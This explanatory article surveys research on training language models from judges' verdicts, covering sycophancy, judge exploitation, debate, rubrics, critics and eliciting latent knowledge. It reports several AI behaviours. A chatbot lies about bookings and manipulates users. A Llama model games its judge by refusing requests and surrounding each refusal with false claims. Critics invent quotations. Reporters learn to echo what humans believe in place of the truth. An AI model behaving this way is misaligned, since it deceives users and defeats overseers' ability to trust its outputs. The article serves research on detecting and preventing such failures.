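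Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about completed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. That is harder to recognise as a fault, because a travel assistant may have good reasons to question a trip.

Williams and colleagues designed the users, so they knew which ones would reward harmful advice and whether a booking had gone through. They could measure what the chatbot did to win approval, but they had to assume that some real people give ratings like these. They also considered one setting unrealistic, in which users who followed harmful advice had a good experience straight away and then rated the chatbot more highly.

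OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, a commercial model used in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

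OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also led OpenAI to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. If people like a model that agrees with them, asking whether they like it won't reveal that it agrees too much.

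The episode can't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It considered the ratings useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

### How much approval does flattery earn?

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of agreement on ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often on average. The comparison included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's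 side 51 percent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They were randomly assigned either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was readier to disagree. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent higher on how right they had been, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

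They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reported that people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. It also suggests that people's attitudes may have changed because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

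In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. A warm, human tone made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their judgment, and neither did whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Labeling advice as AI-written would therefore probably do little to protect people from flattery.

Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so the extra approval is a measured effect of sycophancy. It is harder to say how much of that approval was mistaken, because nobody knows who was at fault in 800 private quarrels. The forum's votes are also verdicts, made by people who had heard only the writer's side, though they still found against the writer. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a model on the ratings, so their experiments measure what a model could gain by flattering people, not whether it would learn to do so.

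Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs, values or actions. They estimated that fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million sampled conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The risks were greatest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. A language model classified the conversations using only the transcripts, which could show that Claude had called someone's partner a narcissist after hearing one side of the story, but not whether that was true.

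Developers can train on something other than raw thumbs-up ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write prompts that might lead a chatbot to undermine the user's judgment, for example by making a moral decision for them, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. They then generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the answer the reward model scored highest from larger and larger groups. If the reward model had strongly favoured the same kind of answers as users did, the share of selected answers that undermined the user's judgment should have risen as the groups grew, but it hardly changed. This suggests that the reward model neither encouraged such answers much nor reliably discouraged them. The prompts were artificial and the classification was noisy, so the real effect could differ in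 either direction.

### Small judges that imitate a large one

An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, is much cheaper than a person and doesn't tire. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested such judges on requests whose answers no program can check. Their reference judge, OpenAI's large model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge.

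Next, the researchers trained three small models to get high scores from these judges, and had the reference judge score the results. With judges that didn't reason, most models eventually got the maximum score from the judge they trained against, but their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, which looked like a success.

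The researchers then inspected 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround each refusal with false claims that made it seem correct, and it did this in all 100. The trick fooled the small judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, putting it ahead of several much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5. The trick still worked after the reference judge's instructions were rewritten to warn about it.

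The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers did little to predict these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters scored 89.3. A judge with 14 billion parameters that didn't reason scored 87.8, or 89.7 when it had a list of scoring criteria for each request. Models trained against the larger judge, with or without the list, received high scores from it and low scores from the reference judge.

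Reasoning helped only under certain conditions. When the small judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without imitating the reference judge's reasoning, models exploited them just as they exploited judges that didn't reason. Very short reasoning also worked badly. One possible explanation is that a judge that imitates the reference judge closely enough acquires its weaknesses, so a model that learns to fool the small judge can also fool the reference judge.

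Liu and colleagues could measure the gap between a small judge and the reference judge because both scored the same answers. They had no such measure of the gap between the reference judge's scores and good writing, and found it only by reading the answers. It was obvious because the model had written refusals instead of stories. If the model had written stories with a subtler fault that the judges scored highly, the researchers might have missed it.

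### Which of a judge's mistakes does a model find?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems with known answers, using seven different language models as judges. The judge decided whether the model's answer matched the correct one. A separate program recorded whether the answer was correct, but this had no effect on the reward. All but one of the judges often accepted some answers that contained no mathematics.

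The researchers found only 19 such empty answers in about 175,000 of the model's own attempts, so they added 14 kinds of them to its earlier training, some more often than others. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs that followed.

Lyu and colleagues could predict which kind of empty answer the model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose the model writes 256 answers at each training step. If 4 percent of them are a certain phrase and the judge accepts that phrase 60 percent of the time, the phrase earns about six rewards per step. If another phrase makes up only 0.3 percent of the answers, it earns fewer than one reward per step, even if the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time. The model should exploit the common phrase first. This calculation picked the right exploit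 in all 12 runs, whereas the exploit the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the original model had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. This is because the training method compares eight answers to the same problem and gives an accepted answer more weight if the judge rejected most of the others. An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, and about 0.5 if six are accepted. On easy problems, most honest attempts are rewarded, so an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts has little influence on what the model learns, whereas on hard problems it may be the only answer rewarded.

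Here too, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. The researchers compared two related judges, which were 98 and 93 percent accurate. The model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems but the other judge in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the empty answers. Blocking one kind of answer delayed the exploitation only briefly. In two repeated runs, a rule rejected the kind that the model had exploited first, but the model switched to another kind, and the exploitation began 10 and 20 steps later, in runs of 300 steps.

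The program's records make the gap between verdict and truth unusually clear. But the researchers had planted the exploits, and three comparison runs without planted answers produced no exploitation. The study explains which exploit a model adopts once it sometimes produces several, but not how often it would find one unaided. Liu and colleagues' Llama model found its exploit unaided, though it was larger and trained for longer. Its scores from the reference judge began to climb quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

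### Exploiting a judge without planning to

The results of Lyu and colleagues fit Emmons's point that trial and error can reinforce deceptive behaviour in a model with no understanding of its judge. To show deliberate manipulation, researchers would need evidence that the model recognised an answer as bad and chose it for its effect on the judge.

The same process could explain the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users, although its behavior seems closer to manipulation. Users with certain profiles rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice, so the chatbot could have learned in training to associate each kind of profile with the reply that earned approval.

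Williams and colleagues looked for further evidence by letting their trained chatbot reason privately before it replied. In this reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often, it also wrote that it would manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Occasionally it stated a harmful motive without claiming that the user would benefit. These passages describe deliberate manipulation, but they may not show why the chatbot replied as it did, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at an answer, and this chatbot had learned its behaviour without writing any reasoning. Williams and colleagues compared the passages to the way people invent reasons for what they already want to do, and drew no firm conclusion about intent.

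Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the wrong programs in their own experiment, the detector did little better than guessing. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, or the detector may recognise only deception that has been deliberately trained into a model. A developer who relied on it would have missed programs that judges wrongly accepted in nearly half of their assessments.

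If a developer replaces the judge, a trick that a model learned as a habit may stop working, but a model that was deliberately trying to deceive would look for another trick. The Llama model's trick also worked against GPT-4.1, but that doesn't show whether it was a habit or a deliberate plan, because GPT-4.1 and the reference judge may have the same weakness.

### When training on verdicts improved the answers

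Training on verdicts can also make a model better. Even with non-reasoning judges, some of Liu and colleagues' models scored higher with the reference judge before their scores fell, and larger judges generally led to higher peaks. A developer with a better judge can stop training at the peak, but one who has only the training judge sees its scores keep rising and has no obvious reason to stop.

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at the company Gnani.AI built a judge that compares the helpfulness of two open-ended responses, and trained a model with about 32 billion parameters on the judge's verdicts. The training raised the model's scores on two tests with known answers, by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 points on a test of knowledge.

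The cause of the improvement isn't clear. The model left fewer answers empty or unfinished on most of the tests where the researchers tracked this, which may explain part of the improvement. The judge had also learned from labels from other models, and the researchers hadn't checked its verdicts on Indian languages against human preferences.

The same training made the model worse at tasks where a helpful-sounding reply was the wrong kind of reply. When a task called for a short answer taken directly from a passage, the model put the answer inside a full sentence. Its replies contained the right words about as often as before, but its scores fell by 24 to 38 points. When translating into English, it often copied out the original text instead. It used the right script 98.6 percent of the time before training on verdicts and 24.5 percent afterwards.

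The judge also never saw the model's private reasoning, so nothing controlled its length. Raj and colleagues tried giving a bonus to the shortest reasoning, but the average length fell from about 6,000 characters to zero while the judge's scores went up. Setting a target length cut the reasoning by 60 percent and lowered the score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. They eventually set a generous limit and penalised only reasoning that exceeded it.

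They also tried, without success, to keep the model accurate by mixing in problems that a program could check. They planned for 70 percent of the training to come from verdicts and 30 percent from these problems. But under their training method, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all pass or all fail, and 35 to 49 percent of the groups for checkable problems were of this kind. Once the method had discarded those groups, verdicts made up about 80 percent of what the model learned from.

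The researchers had more success with a different repair, in which the model imitated the version from before the training on verdicts while answering mathematics and multiple-choice questions. This recovered 81 percent of the lost performance, even though the questions included no translation or short-answer extraction. The model kept all of its gain on the knowledge test and about three-quarters of its gain in programming, but became slightly worse at following instructions and at school mathematics in Indian languages.

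## Can the judge be helped enough for verdicts to track the truth?

In a study by Wen and colleagues, student judges approved nearly half of the incorrect programs the trained model wrote. If someone had given them an input that made a program fail, they could have confirmed the fault in seconds. Checking a reported mistake is often much easier than finding one unaided, so a developer can have other AIs look for mistakes and have the judge check what they find.

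Suppose a judge approves 95 percent of persuasive answers, whether they are right or wrong. An AI trained on those verdicts gains nothing by being right. If a helper exposes the flaw in 80 percent of the wrong answers, the judge approves only 19 percent of them, which is 76 percentage points below the approval rate for right answers. But if the helper also persuades the judge to reject half the right answers the judge would otherwise have approved, the gap shrinks to 28.5 points.

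### Two AIs argue in front of a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to argue against each other:

1. Both AIs see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

In one example of a debate, a person asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither AI expects another statement to change the person's mind. The person doesn't have to compare every destination, because each AI has a reason to raise the best objection to the other's choice.

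Both AIs still gain by persuading the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would win anyway because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they thought this needed testing in each setting.

They also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that number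 is prime.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

Bob wins that debate because he can tell which half is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it doesn't contain the factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he has to say which one, and finding out could take more computing than anyone has. If he chooses the wrong range,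 Alice wins.

A long explanation of a recession could hide a mistake in the same way. A judge who accepts any argument the opponent can't refute will accept the false explanation, but a judge who rejects every argument too long to check will also reject correct ones.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. They continue with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. For this last claim, Alice's reward is

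a(J − p),

where p is Bob's probability and J is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The number a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign. Earlier rounds work similarly, with Bob's estimates for the smaller claims taking the place of J.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. That gives every claim a 90 percent chance of being true and still implies that the number isn't prime. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is.

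An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10. The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with d levels. With three levels, that minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when it is 10. Noise in training could easily hide rewards that small.

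Bob can still defeat an unstable false argument, but a true argument will also lose if it has no stable version. Each step must also have few parts, because the proof's limit on Bob's computing grows roughly eightfold with each additional part. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

The proof treats the person's verdict on the final small claim as correct. That is reasonable if the claim is that a certain study had 501 patients. But if the question is whether a patient would have recovered without surgery, splitting it into smaller claims never leads to one that someone can observe.

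Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the method on reading questions, using models with one billion parameters as prover and estimator. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Models this small can barely follow the rules (the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability), so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. But it shows that a proof about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

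### Does debate help people find the truth?

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about short stories. Judges had up to five minutes to look through the story and read quotations from it. They chose the right answer 74.8 percent of the time without arguments and 72.2 percent of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, not a significant difference.

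*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate did improve accuracy on questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to judges being able to question the debaters. The judges also couldn't read the story at all, so they had more to learn from debaters who had.

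The newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Around half began with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true.

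| Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with several judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy improved significantly with debate but not with the single adviser. However, the debate group started below chance, and its final score isn't clearly above it. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after, while guessing would make about 46 right. Voting helped, but accuracy hardly changed when people discussed the debate in groups.

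AI judges gave mixed results in the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and one disagreed with the other two, that copy gave up its answer 26 percent of the time if it was right, but only 18 percent of the time if it was wrong.

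The statements Carro and colleagues used all had known answers, so a debater could support the correct answer with facts that a reader might recognise. Their result is therefore more relevant to an explanation that rests on disputed facts than to advice on whether to emigrate, where two honest debaters could agree on every fact and still recommend different things.

### Training an AI against a critic

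Those experiments used debaters that had not been trained to persuade their judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve hard maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic of its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept six times, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

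Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in its solutions as though it were the judge or an opponent. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained such comments. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The difference between the peaks with and without a critic is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic. This stability matters more for questions without known answers, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

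The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to criticize them, because it was rewarded for every rejection. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that judge's verdicts more reliable.

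Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects where answers can't be checked. They warn that in those subjects a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. A false quotation from a solution is easy to expose because the solution is on the page, but an invented motive for a politician's decision may be impossible to disprove.

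### Scoring an answer point by point

A developer can also give the judge a scoring list, or rubric, which divides a good answer into separate points. The judge scores each point, and the reward can be a weighted average,

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where s is the score for a point and w is its weight. A hypothetical list for the patient considering back surgery might look like this, with scores out of 10.

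| Point | Weight | Balanced answer | Slanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that surgery brings faster relief | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Says that long-term results are similar without it | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Addresses how the pain affects the patient's life | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Uses clear, reassuring language | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Weighted average | | 9.0 | 9.4 |

The slanted answer urges the patient to have the operation and mentions the long-term results in its last sentence. Leaving them out would lose points under the list, but the answer can still bury them and make up the lost points with reassurance.

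In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an AI could cheat on such lists. For each point, one model wrote a response intended to score highly while violating the point's purpose. A judge scored the response, and another model, which didn't know the score or the strategy, decided whether the response cheated. With their original list, 46.4 percent of the attempts both scored highly and cheated. Rewriting the points, for example by capping the score when an answer had a certain fault or by naming things the judge shouldn't reward, lowered the figure to 36.0 percent. Lists produced by one rival method let through about 30 percent, which is still a lot.

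Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how many cheating responses a list let through. The lists that produced the most agreement did not let through the fewest. If a list rewards a "clear, factual" answer about a shop's returns policy, several judges may all give high scores to a fluent reply that promises 60 days when the policy allows 30.

Roy and colleagues drew the points on their lists from pairs of answers that people had compared. Keeping only the points that matched people's choices raised a judge's accuracy at predicting those choices from 65.0 to 68.6 percent. But this accuracy measures agreement with people's preferences, and if people preferred confident answers, confidence could become a point on the list.

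Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on these scores, so their experiment doesn't show how often training would find such tricks. Liu and colleagues did train models, and lists written by the large reference judge didn't stop those models from exploiting a judge that didn't reason. The requests in both experiments were open-ended, so there was no independent record of the right answer. This makes them more like requests for advice than a maths test is, but it also means that quality was measured by what people or other models thought of the answers.

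A judge using a list also gives credit only for what its writer thought to include. If an AI discovers that a restaurant's owner entered a loan as income, a judge using a list about rent, prices and customer numbers gives it no credit. The developer could add a general point such as "identifies the main cause", but then the judge would have to decide what the main cause was.

### Critiques and checks on each step

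A critic can look for problems that no one has listed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model answer programming problems or visual puzzles and argue for its answer. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They tested five pairings of strong models with weaker judges.

In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general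 rule, but the explanation is plausible. For example, a critic can name an input that breaks a program, and the judge can check the objection by working through what the program does with that input.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers first check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check requires questions with known answers. A developer who wants help judging explanations of recessions would have to test the critic on another subject, such as programming, and hope that it also outperforms the judge on recessions.

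Elasky and colleagues also describe earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, but the AI sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

Finding a mistake may also be easier than convincing the judge that it matters. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to set a critic's reward, without showing them to the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when it was rewarded for assessing them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspected that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

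Checking an argument one step at a time may be easier for a judge, but a judge who samples only a few steps will probably find them sound even when the argument contains a mistake. If an argument has 20 steps, and each is right 98 percent of the time independently of the others, all 20 are right only about 67 percent of the time.

Kenton and colleagues had their solver write short, numbered steps to make its solutions easier to follow. The solver's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, perhaps because the format made it harder for the model to solve the problem. The judge still gave one verdict on the final answer, so the experiment didn't test rewarding each step separately. The accuracy measure also wouldn't detect bad reasoning behind a correct final answer.

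When a judge can't check a conclusion, the steps behind it may be all they can check. In a forecast of the sea level in 2100, they can check the measurements, the units and the arithmetic. This catches mistakes and makes them harder to hide. But the forecast could pass all these checks and still leave out an important process.

### Evidence and argument

Irving and colleagues noted that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. More rounds of debate wouldn't help the judge decide. Their method lets debaters reveal small parts of a large document or image, but it works only if those parts can't be faked.

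One safeguard is for the AI's help to lead the judge to something that the AI's wording can't change. In the debates about short stories, as *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the debaters could use certified quotations, so a judge who hadn't read the story still had some reliable text to go on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute over a large software change that narrows to which version of a library is running, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

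Calculations can do this too. If a critic says that a restaurant would have lost money even with free rent, the judge can check this by subtracting the rent from its costs. If the critic says only that the original explanation is "superficial", the judge has another opinion but nothing new to check.

Accurate quotations can be used to support a false answer. In one story used by Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship accurately and argued that its masters were probably bounty hunters. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge could confirm by searching the text.

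A judge deciding whether a patient would have recovered without an operation has no complete record to search. One debater can cite patients who recovered without surgery, the other can cite patients who didn't, and all of those records may be accurate. A better account of the patient's symptoms might narrow the comparison to more similar people, but the debaters could then only argue about which of them the patient most resembled.

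## Can an AI be graded only on questions that resolve and trusted on the rest?

If a developer can't establish what would have happened to a patient without back surgery, one proposal is to stop grading answers to that question. The developer would reward the AI only for answers to questions that resolve, such as weather forecasts and calculations. Patients would still ask the AI about surgery, hoping that the honesty it learned on the graded questions carries over to this one.

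Since human judgments of its answers don't affect the AI's reward, training gives it no reason to persuade anyone that high rent closed a restaurant. But developers must also keep those judgments out of the choice of which version to release. If a developer trains five versions on weather forecasts and releases the one whose advice testers like best, the testers' opinions still shape the advice. The forecasts must also be graded by what actually happened, for instance by using events that were over before training began.

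But this training doesn't reward honest explanations either. It rewards any rule that forecasts correctly, and two rules that make the same forecasts may produce different explanations of why the restaurant closed.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a fake.

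To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

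Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A direct translator gets the diamond's location from the predictor and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond in full view, both report that it is gone. If the thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there, but nobody can grade that case. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

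Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real outcomes make better labels than people's opinions. For example, an AI that predicts the weather people expect will lose points whenever the weather surprises them. But an AI graded on outcomes could still learn to report what investigators would conclude once they had all the records.

| Question | Truth | What people expect or assume | What investigators conclude later |
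|---|---|---|---|
| Will it freeze tonight? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did high rent close the restaurant, whose owner has destroyed the accounts? | No | Yes | Yes |

Grading the frost forecast penalises an AI that reports what people expect. It can't distinguish an AI that reports the truth from one that reports investigators' conclusions, because both give the same answer whenever a question resolves correctly. The two AIs give different answers about the restaurant, but those answers earn no reward.

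### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues tested each idea by looking for any plausible case in which it would fail. One idea was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred. It would miss only tricks that depend on physics no person understands, and a human operator can't provide examples of those.

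Another idea was to penalise complicated reporters. Imitating people requires a model of everything they believe, while translating one fact might only require looking it up in the predictor. The penalty works if the fact is easy to find. But if the predictor represents the room as a collection of atoms, working out which of them form a diamond may be more complicated than imitating a guard.

Developers could also favour reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's calculation, though this can fail. The theft happens before the guard sees the final video, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner than one that reports what the guard will believe. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then work out that the guard will believe the diamond is safe before it works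 out whether the thief takes it. A reporter trained to answer early could stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where this work was done, invited other people to try. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to those that overcame every counterexample it had already listed. It then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

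One prizewinning proposal penalised sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a series of imagined thefts, the thief takes one second to put a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. An honest reporter's answer is always that the diamond is gone. A human simulator's answer switches to "safe" as soon as the screen goes up too fast to see. But an honest reporter's answers may have to change suddenly too. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" barely changes the stored sentence but reverses its meaning.

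Another proposal was to start with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, then strengthen both in small steps, so that staying honest always takes less change than becoming dishonest. The center noted that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope about ordinary training. The method could fail if a stronger predictor began to represent the world in a completely new way, because learning to read the new representation might be harder for the reporter than imitating people.

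These counterexamples show that training could produce a misleading reporter, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues assumed the worst case because they wanted a method that would still work for AIs far more capable than people. They also thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer. Finding out what real models learn requires experiments.

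### Does accuracy carry over?

Training on real outcomes improves forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to give probabilities for real events. They gave the model only information from before each event and used a proper scoring rule to reward it once the event had resolved. Training cut the model's squared error by 27 percent and halved its calibration error, which measures how far its stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen. The trained model also beat a related model with about seven times as many parameters, both on the researchers' own questions and on questions from Metaculus.

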